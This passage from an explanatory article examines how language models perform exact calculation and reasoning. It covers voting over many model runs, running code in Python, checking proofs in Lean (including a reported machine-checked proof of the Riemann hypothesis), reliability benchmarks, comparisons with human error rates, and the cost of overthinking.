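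Voting among the workers didn't correct the driver's errors, because only one copy of the driver was running. The driver put the four numbers in the wrong order, skipped or repeated calls, or stopped early, in one case after 172 calls. When Pai and Xian corrected every worker's answer, runs in which the driver had made a mistake still failed, so more workers would not have helped. Having several drivers vote on each call might have helped, although the tendency to skip rounds 40 to 47 looks like an error they would share.

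### Is the model doing the exact reasoning?

At each step of the million-move solution, the model only read a position, applied one of two rules and wrote the new position, usually correctly. The program made the solution long and exact by repeating the step a million times, storing the position, rejecting malformed replies and counting the votes. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes the achievement as flawless execution of a known plan, and the researchers supplied that plan.

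This doesn't make the result trivial. Computer memory also relies on error correction, because bits occasionally flip, yet it stores numbers reliably. A model that is right 99.78% of the time, with mostly independent errors, is a good enough component for an exact machine. No amount of voting would make Llama 3.2 3B good enough.

But the result is evidence about the whole system, not proof that a language model can execute a million steps. A few lines of code could replace the model, and the system would still solve the puzzle. Replacing the program with the model, as Pai and Xian partly did by leaving the driver to keep track of its own place, would bring errors back after a couple of hundred steps.

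The method also needs a task that splits into small steps, each of which the model can do from a short description of the current state. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how many important problems can be split this way. In a preliminary experiment, they had GPT-4.1 mini do the splitting as well. It broke a multiplication into two simpler problems, then broke those up in turn. The system chose both the splits and the answers by vote. With enough votes, it correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers in the test and 95% of the six-digit pairs. A program still controlled when the model ran, stored the partial results and counted the votes.

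## What changes when the model can run programs and proof checkers?

In the million-move Tower of Hanoi, an ordinary program stored the positions and counted the votes, but the model still worked out every move. Many assistants can now run code, in Python for example, to do a calculation exactly, so the model only has to specify what to calculate.

Suppose a user asks for 4,738,291,056 × 3,905,617,284. The model writes a one-line program:

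`print(4738291056 * 3905617284)`

The surrounding software pauses the model and passes this line to an interpreter, the program that executes Python code. The interpreter returns the 20-digit result, 18505951444936211904. The software adds this to the text, and the model copies it into its reply. Python multiplies whole numbers exactly at any length that fits in the computer's memory, so the same method would work for 200-digit numbers.

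Python did the multiplication here. The model chose to use Python, picked the right operation, copied 20 digits into the program and copied 20 digits out. If it had dropped the zero from the first number, Python would have returned the exact product of the wrong numbers, without any warning.

### The same models with and without code

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) used this division of labour for school word problems. The prompt showed Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, a few problems solved as short programs. In one, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The program stores the three numbers under names such as `bagel_cost`, multiplies the number of bagels by their price and subtracts the result from 23. Codex then wrote a similar program for each new problem, and Python ran it.

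Codex solved 65.6% of the GSM8K problems with a chain of thought and 72.0% by writing Python programs. Gao and colleagues made a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. Codex solved 23.1% of these questions with a chain of thought and 61.2% with programs. In 16 of the 25 cases they read, the chain of thought was nearly the same for the small and large numbers, so the main problem was arithmetic. But the score with programs also fell by about 11 points, although Python handles large numbers as easily as small ones.

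*Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025) compared four reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, which could run code. Across eight tasks, the models with code matched or beat the reasoning models overall, without any extra training.

Such gains could come from running the code or just from writing the solution as code. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by testing six models on 1,113 problems, including arithmetic, sorting and route planning. Each model reasoned in prose, then wrote a program and worked out its output without running it. Python then ran the same program.

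| Model | Prose | Model works out the program's output | Python runs the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 23.6% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.7% | 20.5% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5% | 18.1% | 51.8% |
| Codestral | 15.0% | 15.8% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.1% | 12.9% | 49.1% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 12.7% | 13.2% | 42.1% |
| All six | 17.2% | 17.4% | 48.8% |

Writing code made almost no difference unless Python ran it. In 33% of cases, the model worked out a program's output incorrectly, but Python ran the same program and got the right answer. The model was right and Python wrong in only 1.6% of cases. Running the code also eliminated Claude Haiku 4.5's nine-point lead over GPT-4o mini.

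The scores with Python may understate what the models can do. All six models scored zero in all three conditions on 106 problems, which included sorting, scheduling and shortest paths. Textbook programs solve such problems, so the test probably posed or graded them wrongly.

The evidence on stronger models is thinner. On a set of 350 problems, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 42.6% in prose to 54.0% with Python, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 52.7% to 77.5%. But these percentages exclude answers that the grading software couldn't read, which left only 138 of Opus's 350 answers with Python. If the excluded answers are counted as wrong, Opus's accuracy is 50% in prose and 31% with Python.

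### Errors that remain

A calculator helps only if the model calls it. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on 4,000 arithmetic questions. They counted a question as needing the calculator if the model got it wrong at least once in ten attempts without one. Qwen3-8B didn't call the calculator on 24% of the questions where it needed it, and the other three models didn't on 70% to 75% of theirs. Qwen3-8B also made 1,526 unnecessary calls, which mostly waste time.

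The model also has to copy the right numbers into the call. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction*, found that GPT-3 could copy random numbers of up to 80 digits almost perfectly but had trouble beyond 30 digits when all the digits were the same. When GPT-3 added long numbers by calling an exact function for each column, accuracy still fell as the numbers grew, because it sometimes gave the function the wrong digit. Accuracy stayed at 100% for numbers of up to 30 digits when GPT-3 only wrote instructions for moving a cursor and adding the digits found there. Newer models also make input mistakes. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested consistently put wrong values or wrong types of data into their tool calls.

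Writing the right program is often harder than copying a given calculation into a tool. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave several models a calculator. Four of them, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 3 27B, got practically every product of two to seven numbers right. They got only 56% to 65% of the GSM-Hard word problems right, because they also had to work out what to calculate. A limit of 512 tokens per reply may have caused some of these failures.

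A user may not notice when a program fails. In Tong and colleagues' experiment, about 30% of the failed programs contained invalid code, crashed or ran out of time. A model can detect these failures and try again. The other 70% ran normally but returned a wrong answer. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends combining code execution with a separate check on the solution.

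Some models answer incorrectly even when a tool gives them the correct result. Llama 3.2 3B called the calculator for all 1,000 of Wu and colleagues' longest multiplications, which squared numbers of up to 40 digits, and got every one wrong. On the shorter multiplications, requiring it to use the calculator corrected none of its errors and made it get 166 wrong that it had got right without help. This is an extreme case, since three larger models got between 95% and 100% of the longest multiplications right.

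### Checking every step of a proof

An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, right or wrong. A proof checker rejects wrong work, which makes it a much stronger safeguard.

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A proof in ordinary prose skips steps that a trained reader can fill in, but Lean needs every step, down to the basic rules of logic. A small program called the kernel checks each step, and Lean rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the axioms or from something already proved. Most Lean projects build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

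With a checker, even a very unreliable model can produce a correct proof. Suppose one in a thousand of a model's attempts at a proof is correct. Voting would almost never find the correct one. But if the attempts are independent, 3,000 of them have a 95% chance of including at least one correct proof, and Lean will identify it. Researchers call the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct pass@k. Without a checker, a high pass@k is of little use, because nobody knows which attempt to trust.

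On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). This gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

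Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines long. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Nobody could check that much text by reading it. If each line had an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing an unnoticed error, the chance that all 17 million lines were right would be about 1 in 24 million.

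The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had checked four things, following a list that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days earlier:

- Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
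- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

The last check used several programs because a bug in Lean's kernel could cause it to accept a false proof. Two of the other checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't do this. Rubinstein (2026) ran further checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results behind the theorems.

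Any wrong steps Claude wrote along the way don't matter, because the proof checker would have rejected a final proof that contained them. A 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a person, appeared at about the same time without such a check. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

### What a checker can't settle

Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what its writer meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the number line, a compact set is closed and bounded, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1. In the correct formal version, if the set isn't empty, it contains a point x where the function is at least as large as at every point y in the set.

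Without the condition that the set isn't empty, the statement is false, because an empty set contains no point x. Changing the order of x and y is more dangerous. The statement then says that for every y there is some x where the function is at least as large as it is at y. This is trivially true, because x can be y itself, so Lean would accept a very short proof. Someone who didn't read the statement closely might think the real theorem had been proved.

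*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models translate a statement into valid Lean code with the wrong meaning. GPT-5.2, with search tools and feedback from Lean, translated 227 statements from university textbooks. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as valid code, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that at least 23.8% of all the translations were valid Lean but did not match the original statement. Feedback from Lean made more translations compile, but the judges rejected nearly half of these additional translations.

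The judge accepted 83% of the translations from each of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% from GPT-5.2 without tools. A second review found only four real mistakes among the two newer models' 54 rejected translations, but Claude Opus 5.5 did part of that review, so it was partly checking its own work.

Translating a wrong argument can also correct it by accident. Experts found that *LeanSide* (2026), a system that uses Lean to check students' proofs, misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. For example, if a student forgets to transpose a matrix, the Lean version may not compile, and the software may then fix the mistake instead of reporting it.

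People make translation errors too. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, many of them unsolved problems. Contributors have corrected 291 that didn't match their intended meaning. The project regularly runs automated provers on the collection, and most of the proofs and disproofs they find reveal errors in the statements. Software verification has the same weakness. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), the team that verified seL4, the core of an operating system, had to revise its formal specification extensively to match the intended behaviour.

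For the Riemann hypothesis this risk was small, because experts only had to vet one short statement and could leave the 17 million lines to the checkers. Experts can't learn from the checkers why the hypothesis is true, though. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. He has also checked a much shorter Lean version of about 76,000 lines, which appeared on 25 November.

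### Do tools count?

Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but anyone who can do it on paper knows how to multiply. By the same reasoning, a model that calls Python when it should, and uses it correctly, can calculate exactly. In his reply to Apple, Lawsen similarly accepted a program as a solution to the Tower of Hanoi.

Others object that the exactness comes from software that programmers wrote. Python multiplied correctly long before ChatGPT existed, and it returns the same product whether a person or a model writes the code. *How LLMs Can Be Assisted To Do Arithmetic Correctly* (Posch, 2026) describes an experimental program that detects a calculation in a model's internal values and inserts the exact result before the model answers. The program only partly worked, and Posch concludes that a language model is the wrong tool for replacing a calculator.

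Pencil and paper is a better comparison for a chain of thought than for Python. Paper stores intermediate results, but the person still does every step. A Python interpreter does the steps itself, like a pocket calculator. In Tong and colleagues' results, the same programs gave the right answer 49% of the time when Python ran them and 17% of the time when the models did. Success with Python therefore doesn't show whether larger models can execute a procedure exactly themselves.

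Python does all of the multiplication, and a user could get the same result without a language model. Lean's kernel, by contrast, only accepts or rejects a proof. Programmers made that check exact, but Claude and Alpöge still had to find the proof.

Sato gives practical reasons to keep testing models without tools, even though a system with a calculator might never make a mistake in multiplication. A model may answer a small multiplication directly because it looks easy, and get it wrong. In a long task, it may also skip calculator calls to save space in its context. In both cases, the model's own error rate still affects the result.

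## How do accuracy and speed compare with people and with ordinary programs?

Whether a model's error rate is good enough depends on what the model replaces. A processor practically never makes a mistake when adding whole numbers, whereas a clerk with a pencil sometimes does and takes much longer.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of 544 prompts that most people find easy. More than half of the prompts include images. In one, the model must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts form 136 families of four, which share the same logic but differ in wording, objects or layout. The researchers tested 18 models, which had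 no access to search or code.

Most published scores are either the share of single attempts that succeed or pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The exam's main score uses pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. A model that answers a prompt correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, has a pass@4 of 99.99% but a pass^4 of only 66%. To pass a family on the strict score, a model has to answer each of the four prompts correctly four times, or 16 correct answers in total.

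The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and scored 100% on the family version of pass@4, but they averaged 85.8% on the strict score. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

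These scores would have been lower if errors were independent. Astra got 97.8% of single answers right, so with independent errors it would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). Its mistakes must therefore be concentrated in certain families. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks, because the errors compound. If every step carried the same risk, a model with 97% accuracy per step would fail more than half of 23-step tasks. When errors are as concentrated as Astra's, the failure rate depends much more on which steps the task contains.

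Many of the hard steps involve interpreting images. Kelly and colleagues classed 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects made up 23%. Since 316 of the 544 prompts include an image, prompts with images must have been answered wrongly at least about twice as often as prompts without. Extra reasoning also helped much less with images than with text. Only a small part of the exam tests exact calculation, with three families on arithmetic and eight on manipulating symbols by a rule.

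The researchers deliberately looked for questions that models fail, so these percentages are not everyday error rates. They started from mistakes widely shared on social media. They then kept a new question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and only if such a failure would look absurd. A random sample of easy questions would probably give higher scores. The five models were also older than the exam's top scorers, so the filter would have discarded any easy question that only the newer models get wrong. Davis made the same objection to Alexander's retest of GPT-3.

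People did worse than the best models on a single attempt. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8%, and that at least three of four raters had answered each family's original question correctly. This selection favoured people because it removed questions they found hard and kept those that models found hard. Even so, an average of 90.8% would mean that one of the four raters missed more than a third of the questions. A fairer comparison would also ask each person for all 16 answers in a family, though boredom would then start to matter.

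### How often people slip

Research on office work gives comparable figures. Raymond Panko, who collected studies of spreadsheet errors for many years, estimated that people make undetected errors in about 0.5% of simple mechanical actions, such as typing, and in about 5% of more complicated ones, such as writing a line of code. In experiments, people who build spreadsheets typically get 1% to 5% of the formulas wrong. Even at 1%, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas has a 63% chance of at least one mistake.

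Adults also make mistakes on multiplication tables they have known since childhood. When psychologists ask for quick answers, students get several per cent of single-digit products wrong. Most wrong answers are neighbouring entries in the table, such as 28 (4 × 7) for 4 × 8. The small Qwen2.5 model that answered 42 (2 × 21) for 1 × 21 made a similar mistake.

Long multiplication on paper is harder, and few people do it with more than a few digits. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, an essay on a University of Notre Dame website, points out that nobody tests nine-year-olds on six-digit by eight-digit products. A child passes by getting every four-digit product right, which OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini could also do. The model scored 69.2% on six-digit by eight-digit products, but the essay's author suspects that people would also make mistakes on these and soon lose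 patience.

A rough calculation supports that suspicion. Multiplying two 15-digit numbers by the school method takes 225 single-digit products. A person who made an undetected slip in 0.5% of them would get all 225 right about a third of the time, and would still have to do the additions. In Kreitner and colleagues' test, GPT-5 with maximal reasoning got 97.8% right on numbers of up to 15 digits.

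People who need exact results check them. Casting out nines, an old check for multiplication, adds the digits of each number repeatedly until one digit is left. For 347 × 286, the digits of 347 give 14 and then 5, and those of 286 give 16 and then 7. Since 5 × 7 = 35, which gives 8, the digits of the product must also give 8. The correct product, 99,242, passes. The wrong answer 99,232 gives 7 and fails, but the check would miss an error that only swapped two digits.

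Rereading catches far fewer errors than people tend to expect. In a 2011 experiment, Barchard and Pace had 195 students type in data sheets. Some typed everything twice and used software to find the differences, while others looked over what they had typed. Those who looked over their entries left about 30 times as many errors as those who typed them twice, and did not do significantly better than students who didn't check at all. Adding readers helps somewhat. When Panko planted errors in a spreadsheet, people working alone found 63% of them and groups of three found 83%.

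Typing everything twice and voting among a model's samples both reduce errors because independent mistakes rarely match. A model can also reread its own work, but the open models in Panda and colleagues' arithmetic test almost never corrected a wrong answer by doing so.

### Is "thinking out loud" too slow?

When ChatGPT was new, an early objection to its chain of thought was that it was slow. In an online discussion in 2023, one writer accepted that the model could run algorithms by "thinking out loud", but argued that at about ten tokens a second it would take far too long on any problem that was both big and hard. The writer had seen it use tens of trillions of operations to explain, in English, how to multiply two three-by-three matrices, a calculation that takes 27 multiplications and 18 additions.

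Another participant replied that people have the same problem, since a brain can do only so much in one thought, and that they get around it by writing down intermediate results. The participant added that speed can improve and that developers could train a model on the results it keeps recalculating, so that it remembers them as people do. The first writer found the comparison with people fair and ended up undecided.

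Both were partly right. Models since then have carried out much longer procedures by writing out their steps. GPT-5, for example, kept running totals over more than 2,000 steps. But models still use vastly more computation than a processor needs for the same arithmetic.

For each token, a language model performs about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Active parameters are those the model uses for that token, since some models use only part of their network each time. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, asked an early reasoning model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" The model has 32 billion parameters and wrote 901 tokens, which comes to an estimated 58 trillion operations.

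A processor adds 2 and 3 with a single instruction. A processor core that does three billion additions a second would need more than five hours to do 58 trillion.

Later models vary widely in how much they write. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how much reasoning models produced on 1,460 simple questions, such as how long a one-metre steel rod is in centimetres. The table applies the two-operations rule to two of the models tested in that paper and to QwQ.

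| Model | Question | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 2 + 3 | 32 billion | 901 | 58 trillion |
| Qwen3-235B | Average simple question | 22 billion | 1,632 | 72 trillion |
| gpt-oss-120b | Average simple question | 5.1 billion | 154 | 1.6 trillion |

Even with reasoning switched off, Qwen3-235B would need about half a trillion operations for an addition whose question and answer total a dozen tokens, whereas a processor needs one.

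The comparison is slightly unfair to the models. Their operations are low-precision multiplications and additions, and a modern graphics processor does hundreds of trillions of these every second. The model also starts from a sentence in English, while the single instruction runs only after a programmer has turned the question into two numbers and an operation.

### Thirteen ways to add 2 and 3

QwQ's 901-token answer contained 13 solutions. The first took 39 tokens and was correct, but the model went on to break the sum into smaller steps, count objects, check the answer by subtraction, set up equations and convert the numbers to binary and Roman numerals. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as ordinary models on this question. Across three sets of mathematics problems, when a reasoning model found the right answer, its first solution was correct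 more than 92% of the time. The models also tried more solutions on the easier problems.

Researchers call this overthinking. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, tested 14 models and found that reasoning made them five to twenty times slower on simple questions, with little or no improvement. Their results for Qwen3-235B show where the extra words pay off:

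| Problems | Words, reasoning off | Words, reasoning on | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-grade word problems | 47 | 320 | 97.4% | 100% |
| Fifth-grade word problems | 127 | 702 | 76.0% | 90.4% |
| GSM8K | 118 | 1,022 | 74.8% | 91.5% |
| Easiest date calculations | 71 | 261 | 95.9% | 99.4% |
| Hardest date calculations | 324 | 3,336 | 8.7% | 45.4% |

The harder date problems require counting hundreds or thousands of days and accounting for leap years. Reasoning greatly improved accuracy on these problems, but more than half of the answers were still wrong.

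On easy questions, reasoning removed a large share of the errors even though accuracy rose only slightly. On the first-grade problems, it removed every error. In Aggarwal and colleagues' test, it cut Claude Sonnet 4's error rate from 2.6% to 0.7% and Qwen3-235B's from 3.1% to 1.7%. Accuracy had little room to improve in that test because the researchers had kept only questions that another model answered correctly eight times out of eight. Someone who wants a quick answer may not think two percentage points justify hundreds of tokens, but removing roughly half or more of the errors matters a lot for a calculation that has to be right every time.

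Much of the reasoning still comes too late to help. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five open models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after they had settled on an answer. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), researchers cut off a chain of thought after each step and have the model answer several times from there. They count as excess every token written after accuracy first reaches its peak. A model can't use this method to decide when to stop, because finding the peak requires knowing the right answer.

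*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that a non-trivial number of chains of thought reached a correct answer but then continued to a wrong one.

### Choosing how much to think

By 2026, users could limit this waste by adjusting a model's effort setting. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, describes settings that range from none or low to maximum in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, so higher effort costs more. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 increased the average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens.

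A small amount of reasoning often brings most of the improvement in accuracy. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), a study of mazes shown as images, GPT-5.4 solved 12 mazes with no reasoning, 85 with low effort and 91 with medium effort. Claude models solved between two and six at every setting, so more reasoning doesn't help every model on this task.

Some recent models often skip reasoning. *CLASHarness* (2026) measured this in models operating a computer through tool calls. Even at high effort, Claude Opus 5 wrote no reasoning before 76% of its calls and averaged 47 reasoning tokens per call. GPT-5.6 Sol skipped reasoning on 10% of calls and averaged 94 tokens, while Gemini 3.5 Flash almost never skipped it and averaged 446. Most clicks probably need little thought, so these figures don't show how much the same models would reason about an arithmetic problem.

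Long calculations are still slow and expensive. An earlier version of *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (Kreitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation, and concludes that calculations with several such steps are infeasible. In the later version, GPT-5 averaged 8,749 tokens per multiplication. That would take almost 15 minutes at the early 2023 speed of ten tokens a second, and about a minute and a half at 100 tokens a second. At GPT-5's launch price of $10 per million output tokens, each multiplication would cost about nine cents.

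Multiplying two 15-digit numbers by hand takes 225 single-digit products. A person who takes three seconds for each would need 11 minutes, plus time for the additions. At 100 tokens a second, the model is therefore several times faster than a person. Python does the same multiplication in well under a millionth of a second.

Voting raises the cost. Solving the million-move Tower of Hanoi with GPT-4.1 mini was projected to cost $3,500, or about a third of a cent per move. An ordinary program can work out all the moves in about a second.

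### Where "slow and error-prone" still fits

GPT-5.5 gets 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right without writing any steps, which hardly anyone could do in their head, even with unlimited time. For longer multiplications, a good reasoning model is probably faster and more accurate than an unaided person, though slower than an ordinary program.

Models can still be less accurate than people at long, monotonous work. Claude Opus 5 loses count of identical letters before reaching 200, with or without reasoning, whereas a patient person can count several hundred by crossing them off on paper. The open models in Willette and colleagues' test had similar trouble keeping track of their position in long documents. On such tasks, a model may write thousands of extra tokens without becoming more accurate.

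With pictures, errors are a bigger problem for the models than speed. The best models answer most of DeepMind's questions correctly, but a model can fail a question that combines position and counting just after solving a variant of it. An ordinary program can't easily replace them, because someone would first have to write software that recognises things like mugs and steam.

For a known procedure with clean inputs, such as running a payroll or adding a long column of figures, an ordinary program is faster and more accurate than either a person or a model. A model can get nearly all of that advantage by writing and running such a program, which takes a few dozen tokens. The comparison is closer when most of the work is reading an untidy question and deciding what to calculate, because people are also slow at this and a program can't start until it's done.
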